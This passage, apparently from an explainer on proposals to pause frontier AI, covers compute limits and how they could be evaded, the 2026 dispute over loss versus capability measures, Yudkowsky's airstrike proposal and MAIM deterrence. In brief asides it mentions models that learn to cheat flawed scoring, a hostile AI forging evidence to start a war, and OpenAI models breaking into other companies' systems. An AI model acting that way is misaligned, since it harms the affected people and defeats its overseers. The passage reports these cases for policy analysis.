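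At the declared sites, inspectors could use tamper-proof cameras, measure heat and network traffic, and repeat some of the computations that operators reported. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. Most of these methods have precedents. The IAEA runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities, and two government inspectors work permanently at each American nuclear power plant.

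The weakest part of the inspection plan may be its voting rule. The executive council must approve every inspection of a suspected site by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, which is where the other would most want to look. The draft tries to compensate by letting both countries use their own satellites and spies. A veto would also look suspicious, but it would provide much weaker evidence of a violation than an inspection could.

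The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or reduce the compute needed to train it, since this would undermine the compute limit. But research is much harder to monitor than chips, because a few people with ordinary computers can do some of it. Scher and colleagues reply that the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, and that inspectors could interview many of them. They dislike restricting research but consider it necessary for a lasting halt.

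### Ways around a limit on training

Developers can improve a model a great deal after the main training run, called pretraining, by rewarding it for good attempts at problems (reinforcement learning). In September 2024, OpenAI used this method to produce its first "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. From then on, according to Epoch AI, the best score on its index of AI ability rose 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning.

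Reinforcement learning still takes compute, so a limit on all training would cover it, but it can produce a large improvement with relatively little compute. MIRI's separate limit of 10²³ FLOP is meant to address this, but that is still about a third of the compute used to train GPT-3 from scratch, and a developer could apply it to a much better starting model. A developer might also report one long run as several short ones. Shavit proposed requiring every run to begin from a random network that inspectors can check, which would prevent such splitting but also rule out legitimate work on existing models.

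Companies can also get more out of a model without further training, by letting it compute for longer on each question. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that new AI laws mostly assumed that progress came from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to this alternative. Scher and colleagues chose not to limit the use of existing models because that would require much more intrusive monitoring. In August 2025, they thought models were not yet clearly capable enough that everyday use would bring superintelligence much closer. METR's 2026 finding that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic weakens that assumption considerably, and an agreement signed now would probably have to include monitoring of use as well.

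A cheater could also split the training across many sites. If clusters of 16 chips could work together without losing any speed, 24 of them would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. In practice, slow connections between distant sites waste a lot of time. The draft treats chips that work together as a single cluster wherever they are, and it bans research into training across scattered sites. These rules would make such training illegal but would not help much to detect it.

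Neither plan can recall a model that people have already downloaded. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of them were free to download. Shavit points out that someone who trained a model illegally could copy it without leaving a trace and run it on consumer hardware. Catching a training run a month after it ends might therefore be too late, so inspectors would have to sample chips often enough to catch it in progress.

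Rented chips cause a different problem, because a register of owners does not show who is using them. Some Chinese companies have used rentals to avoid American export rules. Since 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Rented chips are easier for inspectors to deal with than smuggled ones, because they are in a known building and their owner bills the customer, but the country where they are located has to cooperate. MIRI's draft would let countries outside the agreement keep renting chips in member countries, under monitoring, and mentions a ban on such rentals as a possible next step.

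### The 2026 dispute over yardsticks

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing limits on a measure of the model itself instead of on compute. He suggested in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The companies would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

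To calculate perplexity, a tester notes the probability p that the model gave to each word fragment that came next. The average of −ln p is the model's loss, or log-perplexity, and a lower loss means better predictions. Pachocki reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right fragment a probability of about 37 percent and GPT-4 about 40 percent. A recent model with a loss of about 0.76, which converts to a probability of about 47 percent on the same assumption, began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects more new abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68.

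A limit based on perplexity has an advantage over one based on compute. When a company finds a better pretraining algorithm, its models' loss falls and they reach the limit sooner, so nobody has to lower the limit every year to keep up with better algorithms. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thought perplexity was a much better guide than compute for this reason.

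But it misses most of what happens after pretraining, as Pachocki admits. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. By the estimates Lee reports, METR's time horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 6 hours for GPT-5.2. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss might have allowed nearly all of that progress.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but he thought that loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He compared it with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which, as the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain, combines results from many tests into one score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report,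 gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 at almost the same loss. Kaplan also thought companies could manipulate the measure, and that limiting pretraining would push them toward more reinforcement learning. Flawed scoring in reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat, so a badly chosen limit might make models less safe.

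His figures are also evidence against a compute limit. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used far less. A company could have kept its runs smaller than the largest of 2025 and still trained much stronger models.

Kaplan would combine several checks: scores on tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors based at the companies. He would also have companies wait before using a new model to build its successor. Tests of finished models reflect both better algorithms and reinforcement learning, but a company can only run them once the model exists, and the results can be as imprecise as METR's recent time horizons.

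These newer measures are also much harder for outsiders to check than compute, because satellite photos of a data center don't show a model's loss. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* points out that nobody outside OpenAI can verify its figures, because it calculated them on its own private code. The two companies also measure loss on different data and in different units, and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that people can compare only the shapes of their curves. A shared limit would need a common test set that no company had trained on, and inspectors with access to unreleased models.

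Outsiders can't yet check even a short voluntary delay. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see the run begin. The post accepted that some delay had probably happened, because Anthropic had also told investors about it in a prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

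## The dispute over military enforcement

Inspectors can discover a forbidden training run, but they can't stop a government that refuses to end it. Yudkowsky dealt with that case in a few sentences of his TIME essay, and they became the best-known part of his proposal. He made four claims in them:

- If intelligence shows that a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster, other countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".
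- They should fear "a shooting conflict between nations" less than a breach of the moratorium.
- Diplomats should say openly that preventing extinction by AI matters more than preventing a full nuclear exchange.
- Nuclear-armed allies should be willing to "run some risk of nuclear exchange" if that is what it takes to reduce the risk of large training runs.

Most people who believe that AI could kill everyone would agree that extinction is worse than a nuclear war, which would probably leave survivors. They could still think that bombing a data center is a poor way to prevent extinction, or that the benefit would be too small to justify the risk.

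Yudkowsky also wanted the allies to be ready to strike while a country was still building its cluster, before it had trained anything. He didn't mention sanctions or other steps to take first, or say what should happen to a member of the agreement that cheated.

Some readers accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence, and others thought he wanted nuclear strikes. In his notes of 30 and 31 March 2023, he answered that the allies would use conventional weapons. The nuclear risk he had in mind was retaliation by the country they struck, and he supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He also distinguished lawful force by states from violence by individuals. He wrote that he had been blunt because people who propose a law should admit that it is backed by force, and because countries can start a war by accident when they don't know what will provoke one.

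Yudkowsky gave a fuller example in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). In it, North Korea, which probably has around 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data center. He would want diplomats to warn North Korea that the United States and China were terrified and would destroy the site with conventional weapons unless it was shut down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, because it knows how a nuclear exchange would end, but he would accept the risk. In 2023 he had discussed a harder case, Russia, which has thousands of warheads.

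### Misreports and fair criticism

The clearest misreport was Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, which said Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that kept researching AI. He had not proposed a nuclear threat, and his proposed ban covered large clusters and training runs, not all research. The headline was more accurate, since he expected advanced AI to kill everyone and thought preventing that was more important than preventing nuclear war. Vice also quoted the passage itself, so a careful reader could have spotted the mistake.

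Futurism quoted the airstrike sentence accurately, but the article's URL contains the words "bomb datacenters". Yudkowsky complains that opponents have put that phrase in quotation marks as if he had written it, and that some have made up a quotation about "nuking" data centers. The nuclear version is false. "Bombing data centers" is a reasonable paraphrase of an airstrike, but it omits that governments would carry out the strikes and that they would be defending a ban already in force. Someone who heard only the paraphrase might think he wanted activists to attack data centers.

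Vice's main objection was that an American airstrike on a data center in China, or a Chinese one in the United States, would start a war. The United States had just shot down a Chinese balloon, and it would be unlikely to respond more mildly to an attack on San Antonio. This objection does not depend on Vice's mistake, because Yudkowsky's clarification changes who would fire the first nuclear weapon, not how deadly a nuclear war would be.

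### Threatening a nuclear power

Critics asked Americans to imagine being the target of such a threat. In their example, China would bomb data centers in Silicon Valley unless the United States dismantled OpenAI and banned AI research within six months. The American government would almost certainly refuse. It might think China was bluffing, and it would fear that giving in would invite more ultimatums from China and other countries. It would probably hide its data centers and speed up its military AI. When the six months ran out, China would have to either attack a nuclear power or back down, which would make its next threat worthless.

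An important difference in Yudkowsky's plan is that the countries making the threat would have given up the same technology. A government can more easily accept a rule that its rivals also obey than a demand that it surrender an advantage. The coalition would also have less reason to follow one demand with another. This answer works fairly well for a small or isolated country but less so for Russia, whose leaders might doubt that Washington would risk American cities over a data center that had not yet harmed anyone.

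The threat is believable only if the coalition's members think the data center could kill their own people. Critics replied that governments this afraid would do better to cut off the country's chip supply, impose sanctions, restrict its internet access, and spend hundreds of billions of dollars on alignment research. But these measures take time and may not work on a government that already has the chips it needs.

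Another objection is that a country that never signed the treaty breaks no promise by ignoring it. A poor country might be training a medical model to fight a local disease, and foreigners would be killing its people for doing so. Yudkowsky conceded that most agreements bind only their members and that his plan would be extraordinary, but he argued that it was justified because a superhuman AI built anywhere would kill people everywhere.

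In explaining MIRI's draft agreement, Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped, they estimate that another country would probably reach the frontier in a couple of years. A halt meant to last decades would therefore need some way to influence countries that stayed out, though not necessarily through airstrikes.

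The plan would also rely on accurate intelligence. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that did not exist, and a hidden GPU cluster could be harder to identify than a weapons factory. Critics added that a hostile AI could forge evidence of a cluster to start a war between its human opponents.

Some people who shared Yudkowsky's fears worried mainly about their reputation. They expected the passage to make everyone concerned about extinction look like a fanatic, and to lose them the trust of AI companies and officials. Others thought an extreme demand might make moderate ones seem more reasonable. Both effects are hard to measure, but the damage can't have been overwhelming, because within about two months hundreds of prominent people signed a statement that put extinction by AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

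### Whether all arms control rests on force

Yudkowsky's defenders argue that he only stated openly what every serious treaty implies. In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, a 2026 debate on his podcast, Shapira described airstrikes as the last resort against someone who flagrantly violates an agreed policy, which he considered standard for any such proposal. His guest, the AI engineer John Alioto, objected that Shapira was misstating Yudkowsky's position. The essay's text supports Alioto's objection. Shapira had described the violator of a treaty that countries had adopted by a democratic vote, but the essay's threat applied to countries outside the agreement, and it mentioned no vote.

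The defenders' argument holds for domestic law, since the police will eventually use force against anyone who keeps defying a court. It is much weaker for treaties. When a country breaks one, the others usually respond by suspending their own obligations, restricting trade or withholding benefits. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, limited trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined, and every country eventually joined.

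The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not authorize its members to bomb other countries. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and other countries responded with sanctions. Yudkowsky cites nonproliferation as proof that the world can restrain a technology without a global tyranny. Nonproliferation has been a considerable success despite several failures, but he thinks a single failure would defeat an AI ban.

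The case for airstrikes depends on how dangerous a single breach would be. A treaty backed by trade restrictions, which take years to work, is too slow for someone who expects one rogue cluster to produce a superhuman AI that kills everyone. But a person who expects only a somewhat better chatbot can reasonably prefer such a treaty, even if a few countries get away with cheating.

### Osirak and Syria

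Yudkowsky cited Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor as a precedent. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the unfinished reactor near Baghdad because Israel believed Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons. On 6 September 2007, Israel bombed a building in eastern Syria that the International Atomic Energy Agency later judged was very likely a reactor. Neither attack led to a war between Israel and the country it struck, so a government can sometimes destroy a dangerous facility abroad without causing a larger conflict.

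The two cases give little support to the riskier part of his plan, though, because neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons. The closest precedents for striking a nuclear power are attacks on China's nuclear program that the American and Soviet governments considered but decided against. American officials considered one before China's first nuclear test in 1964, and Soviet officials considered one in 1969, when China already had the bomb.

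Israel also relied on surprise in both attacks, whereas Yudkowsky wants the allies to announce in advance exactly what they will destroy and why, so that nobody misjudges them. Israel did not officially admit to the 2007 strike for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria to deny that it had lost a reactor and to avoid retaliating. Public threats might prevent a misunderstanding, but they also make it humiliating for the other government to give in.

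It is also unclear how much the Osirak attack achieved. Yudkowsky thinks that without it, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Some historians argue that the attack pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger, secret weapons program, which ended only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. After an attack, an AI developer might likewise spread its chips over smaller hidden sites, and better algorithms would make those sites more useful every year.

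A more recent attack turned out worse. In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed nuclear facilities in Iran, which had no nuclear weapons. Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities and at an American base in Qatar. The fighting, which stopped after twelve days, shows that even a country without nuclear weapons may hit back.

### The UN Charter

Most of the force Yudkowsky proposes would be unlawful under present international law, though he calls it lawful. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from using or threatening force against one another. His plan depends on a threat, so it would face legal problems even if no strike took place. Countries can't solve this by signing a treaty among themselves, because a treaty does not bind a country that has not consented to it.

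The Charter allows force in two situations:

Article 51 of the UN Charter lets a state defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers think this also covers an imminent attack, and they often judge imminence by a standard from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American ship that British forces destroyed in 1837. Under that standard, the need for force must be "instant, overwhelming", with no time to deliberate. A strike on a cluster under construction would be hard to justify this way, because the danger would arise only after the owner had finished the building, trained a model and lost control of it.

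The UN Security Council can declare a situation a threat to international peace and approve military action. Nothing in the UN Charter stops it from treating a rogue data center as such a threat. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto the decision, so the Council could approve a strike on North Korea only if none of them vetoed it, and Russia could block any strike on its own territory.

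After the Osirak attack, Israel argued that it had acted in self-defense. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter but imposed no sanctions, so Israel faced fairly few consequences for breaking the law. A coalition led by the United States and China might also expect few consequences for an illegal attack.

Yudkowsky also draws his distinction in a way that does not depend on the Charter. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he describes acceptable force as predictable and avoidable, because it comes from a short list of known sources and people can escape it by following a rule they can learn. An announced ban could meet that description even if it broke international law. One reader replied that this supports having predictable rules but not trusting states, since governments also use force capriciously. The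 great powers would have to convince other countries that they would bomb only data centers that broke the ban, and not any rival's data center they disliked.

### The sum of expected deaths

Whether the threat is worth making depends partly on arithmetic. Let *p* be the chance that AI causes human extinction if nobody makes the threat, and *r* the fraction of that chance the threat would remove. Let *n* be the chance of nuclear war that the threat would add, and *s* the share of humanity that such a war would kill. Counting only expected deaths among people alive today, the threat pays if

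p × r > n × s.

Suppose, for illustration, that a full nuclear war would kill 60 percent of the world's 8 billion people, mostly through famine, and that the threat of military force would remove a tenth of the risk from AI but add a 5 percent chance of such a war. The threat would cause 240 million expected deaths (0.05 × 0.6 × 8 billion). Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 99 percent would expect the threat to save 792 million people and so should favor it, while someone who puts that chance at 10 percent would expect it to save only 80 million and so should oppose it.

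The table gives the largest added chance of nuclear war that each person should accept, using the same 60 percent death toll.

| Share of the AI risk that the threat removes | Person who puts extinction at 99 percent | Person who puts extinction at 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 82.5 percent | 8.3 percent |
| A tenth | 16.5 percent | 1.7 percent |
| A hundredth | 1.65 percent | 0.17 percent |
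| None, or the threat makes things worse | 0 | 0 |

The two people's figures differ by a factor of about ten in every row where the threat helps. But the threat's effectiveness matters as much as the chance of extinction. Even someone who is nearly certain of extinction should reject a threat that only drives AI projects into hiding, and critics expect a nuclear power to respond by hiding its projects.

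The target also makes a large difference. If a nuclear exchange with North Korea would kill 1 percent of humanity, or 80 million people, the threat risks a sixtieth as many lives as in the example. On these numbers, even the person who puts extinction at 10 percent should favor a threat that removes a tenth of that risk. Yudkowsky's plan is therefore much easier to defend for North Korea, the case he chose in 2026, than for Russia or China.

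A threat is harder to justify if it has to last for decades. If it adds a 0.5 percent chance of nuclear war each year, it adds 14 percent over the 30 years that Yudkowsky thought alignment might take. If the threat removes a tenth of the AI risk, that 14 percent is still just under the limit for the person who is nearly certain of doom, but the added risk passes the other person's limit of 1.7 percent in the fourth year.

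The formula also compares the threat with doing nothing, which overstates the threat's benefit. If sanctions and chip controls alone could remove 8 of the 10 percentage points of risk, the threat would remove only the remaining 2, and the person who puts extinction at 10 percent should accept no more than a 0.33 percent chance of war. However, the formula also ignores future generations. Extinction would prevent them from ever living, while a nuclear war with survivors probably would not. Someone who therefore considers extinction ten times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive could accept ten times as much risk of war.

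Some objections to the plan don't fit into the formula. A person may think it wrong to kill workers in a country that broke no agreement, whatever the expected total. And nobody has a good way to measure any of the four quantities, so a government could choose numbers to justify a war it already wanted.

### Sabotage between rivals

Two years after the TIME essay, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) described attacks on data centers as something states would probably do anyway. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, who had opposed the six-month pause, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. All three were more conventional figures than the essay's author.

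Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their central idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name plays on mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers dares to attack because the other could destroy it in return. They argue that if one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will fear for their survival and sabotage the project. The rivals might begin by secretly spoiling a training run and escalate to bombing the data center. The three think the leading AI powers are already in this position, and that fear of sabotage could discourage a reckless race.

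The threat of airstrikes would work better with some preparation. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* recommends clear rules about escalation, openness about AI infrastructure, and building data centers away from cities so that an attack is less likely to grow into a wider war. The TIME essay included none of these measures and went straight from an intelligence report to an airstrike, so it gave little practical guidance even to officials who shared Yudkowsky's fears.

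A LessWrong user called Mr Beastly objected that the paper accepts something like a "Hot War" as the default while dismissing a moratorium as "aspirational, but not a viable plan". The objection is partly fair, because Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that rivals can agree to stop, yet their system depends on those rivals agreeing, at least informally, on which projects justify sabotage and how far it may go.

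Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the paper's argument about MAIM into separate claims and examines the grounds for each. A state would have to notice that a rival was close to superintelligence, be frightened enough to act, and be able to do lasting damage without provoking a worse attack. Noticing may be the hardest of these, because outsiders can see that a data center is busy but not what it is training. Nuclear deterrence is simpler in this respect because each side threatens to answer an attack that nobody could miss, whereas under MAIM a state has to attack first, based on a guess about what its rival is training.

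Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied to critics of the idea and restated the paper's argument that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. This prediction about what frightened governments would do may be true, but it does not show that their attacks would succeed, or that the world would be safer if everyone expected them. A September 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, used the same prediction to argue against an American race for superintelligence, on the grounds that the race would invite attacks.

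### Force in MIRI's draft agreement

The draft agreement MIRI published in November 2025 sets out several steps between a violation and an airstrike. A country that suspects another of cheating first asks for an explanation. The accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, but Scher and colleagues wanted a faster procedure because AI can change quickly.

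If that fails, the executive council can investigate. Once it finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", the draft's term for direct measures to stop dangerous AI work. In their notes, Scher and colleagues treat targeted airstrikes as a last resort. A country can also file a complaint that others have misused Protective Actions, which makes it somewhat harder to use the agreement as a pretext for war.

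The draft keeps the most controversial part of the TIME essay, which is that members could also act against countries that never joined. Members would first try to persuade these countries to join by offering security guarantees and access to AI services, and would block exports of chips and chip-making equipment to those that refused. If a country still worked toward superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and then use more forceful ways of disrupting the project.

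| | TIME essay | *Superintelligence Strategy* | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who would use force** | Countries that have agreed to stop | Any state that feels threatened by a rival | Member countries |
| **Target** | A country outside the agreement that builds a large GPU cluster | A state trying to dominate through superintelligence | A member that breaks the rules, or an outsider working toward superintelligence |
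| **Steps before an attack** | None stated | Spying, blackmail, hacking and covert sabotage | Requests for explanation, inspections, export controls and sanctions |
| **Purpose** | Stop all large training runs | Keep any state from gaining sole control | Postpone superintelligence until it is safe |

The draft lets large clusters keep running under inspection, which would make the use of force more urgent if the agreement broke down. A country that expelled the inspectors would already have the chips it needed, and with 10,000 H100s it could finish a training run the size of GPT-4's in about two months. Sanctions rarely change a government's mind that quickly. If the world had instead dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, Scher and colleagues estimate that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would leave far more time for diplomacy.

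The procedure also offers little help if the United States or China is the violator, since they would be the only members of the council at first. Each would have to rely on its own ability to sabotage or strike the other. This is roughly the situation Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe, except that each country would know much more about what the other was doing.

### The dispute in 2026

The argument about Yudkowsky's words resumed in April 2026, after two attacks on the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house and that gunfire followed within three days. Authorities said hatred of AI had motivated the first attack.

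Some commentators called the suspect an activist for PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt frontier AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) and said the suspect had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. Anthony Aguirre, by then chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, the organization behind the pause letter, called the attack "despicable" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026).

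In his debate with Shapira, Alioto argued that the airstrike passage was violent rhetoric that had helped create the atmosphere for such attacks. He agreed that it made no sense to hold people responsible for crimes they condemned and had no part in. Hatred of AI can have many sources, and the motive authorities gave does not show that the TIME essay was one of them.

Yudkowsky responded with a practical argument against private violence, which he hoped would persuade even people who ignored the moral one. He argued that if an attack ruined one AI company, its competitors would buy its chips. If the head of a laboratory tried to shut it down, the owners would hire someone else. Stopping 5 percent of AI research would not save 5 percent of humanity, because superhuman AI would arrive slightly later and kill everyone anyway. He also said that violence was reducing public sympathy for his movement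 and that nonviolent movements succeed more often. Some readers doubted the statistics on nonviolence because successful movements tend to play down their own violence.

The same reasoning rules out some attacks by governments. Destroying one data center achieves little while the others keep running, so Yudkowsky's case for an airstrike applies only if a worldwide ban is already in place. It doesn't justify a country bombing a rival's data center to win the AI race.

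TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reported on a discussion of that second kind of attack in "Superpowers and AGI", a 2026 document by Jacob Stokes, a national security official in the Obama administration. Stokes considered what the United States should do if China were about to develop artificial general intelligence first. He suggested sabotage by hackers or infiltrators, which might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and listed missiles and bombs as the final and most dangerous option. TechRadar's headline presented this last resort as a recommendation, much as some outlets had done with Yudkowsky's proposal in 2023.

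TechRadar also pointed out that data centers were already targets in war, since Iranian missiles had hit some of Amazon's and disrupted American military systems. Those strikes show that an attack can damage a country's computing power, but not that threatening one would persuade a nuclear power to stop training AI. TechRadar also asked how the United States would verify that China had such a system, and whether China would be equally justified in bombing American data centers.

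## How AI companies responded

No company agreed to a halt in 2023 and no government ordered one, so nobody had to decide whether to enforce one. The closest any leading laboratory has come to a pause was in August 2026, when OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks after its models broke into other companies' systems.

### The first answers

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to the pause letter on 13 April 2023, by video at an MIT event. He said it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). He also repeated that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and said it would not be for some time. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says There’s No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet*, he agreed that safety standards had to rise as models improved but did not think the letter was the best way to achieve this.

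Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, complained that the Future of Life Institute's open letter lacked technical nuance. His complaint was fair, since the letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". But OpenAI could have applied the limit more easily than anyone else, because it was the only company that knew how much compute GPT-4 had used.

Altman also said that OpenAI was doing "other things on top of GPT-4" that raised safety problems the institute had left out. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) took him to mean mainly plugins, which let the model search the web, run code and use other companies' services. Selected users were also trying a version that accepted images and could handle about 32,000 word fragments at a time. OpenAI could build these features without a larger training run, so the proposed pause would not have prevented this work.

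On 16 May, Altman told a US Senate hearing that OpenAI had no plans to start training GPT-5 within six months, a period that ran past the end of the institute's six-month minimum in late September. In June he said that there was still a lot of work to do before training started. OpenAI's schedule therefore seems to have roughly matched the letter's minimum request, but it was not a pause, because the company had not promised to keep to it and did not use the time to write shared safety protocols with its rivals. Outsiders also could not confirm that training had not started. In February, Morgan Stanley analysts had concluded from Nvidia's sales figures that it was already under way.

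At the same MIT event, Altman said he thought the industry was "at the end of the era" of giant models and would improve them in other ways, according to BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023). If he was confident of that, a six-month freeze at GPT-4's size would have been a small sacrifice for OpenAI, yet he did not offer one. OpenAI later went back to larger runs. It trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, in its largest run yet, using more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026).

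Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in a podcast interview at the end of March 2023 that the concerns deserved a hearing, but he did not see how a pause could work without government involvement. In May, Google announced that it was training a new model called Gemini. Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, said he would rather see research speed up than stop for six months, and doubted that a pause was feasible.

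Anthropic did not join the call either. That spring it told investors that it planned a model ten times as capable as the best then available, and that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. But on 19 September 2023, days before the institute's proposed six-month pause would have ended, it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. This was the closest of the laboratories' early responses to what the institute wanted, although Anthropic would decide for itself when the condition was met.

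Elon Musk signed the letter and started a competing AI company at about the same time. He registered X.AI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, two weeks before the date on the letter. In April he said on television that he would build a rival to ChatGPT called "TruthGPT", and in November his company released a chatbot named Grok. This may have been hypocritical, but it is also consistent with sincerely wanting everyone to stop while expecting that nobody would.

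### Training after the letter

Epoch AI searched in mid-2025 for models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP and found 33. It could estimate the training compute of 25 of them, and 14 of those estimates are above its figure for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table lists these 14 models by announcement year.

| Announced | Models above GPT-4's estimated compute | Largest, compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
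| November and December 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 2.4 times |
| 2024 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Grok-2, GLM-4-Plus, Doubao-pro | GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, 1.8 times |
| January to May 2025 | Grok-3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.5, Llama 4 Behemoth, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 | Grok-3, 22 times |

Seven companies made these models, two of them Chinese. The compute estimates are rough. Epoch AI inferred some of them from test scores, using a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tried on models of known size. GPT-4 Turbo, estimated at 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, could easily belong below the line, but the increase by 2025 is much larger than the error.

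No company announced a model trained with more compute than GPT-4 in the six months after the letter. A six-month pause would mainly have interrupted Google, which was training Gemini in May and announced its largest version in December. It would probably have required the least change to the plans of OpenAI, the company that had alarmed people most.

Musk's company trained the largest model in the table, less than two years after he had asked everyone to stop at GPT-4's level.

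Spending has continued to rise. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Much of that money pays for answering customers' questions, so training runs did not necessarily grow at the same rate.

### Tegmark's explanation

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told The Guardian in September 2023 that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom" and so had not stopped. He thought many of them privately wanted a pause but feared that their rivals would keep going. He also said he had not expected the letter to stop work on models more powerful than GPT-4, because competition was so intense.

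Tegmark's remark fits the institute's suspicion in March that no company felt able to stop alone, and what signatories told Struckman and Kupiec. He did have an obvious reason, once his demand had failed, to say that he never expected it to succeed. His remark also makes the institute's request look rather odd, because if competition prevents any company from stopping alone, a letter asking companies to stop voluntarily can't work unless it also changes what each expects the others to do.

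Economists call this kind of trap a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose there are only two companies, and each must choose whether to pause or race without knowing what the other will do. The table gives each company's payoff in arbitrary units, where higher is better.

| | Company B pauses | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Company A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

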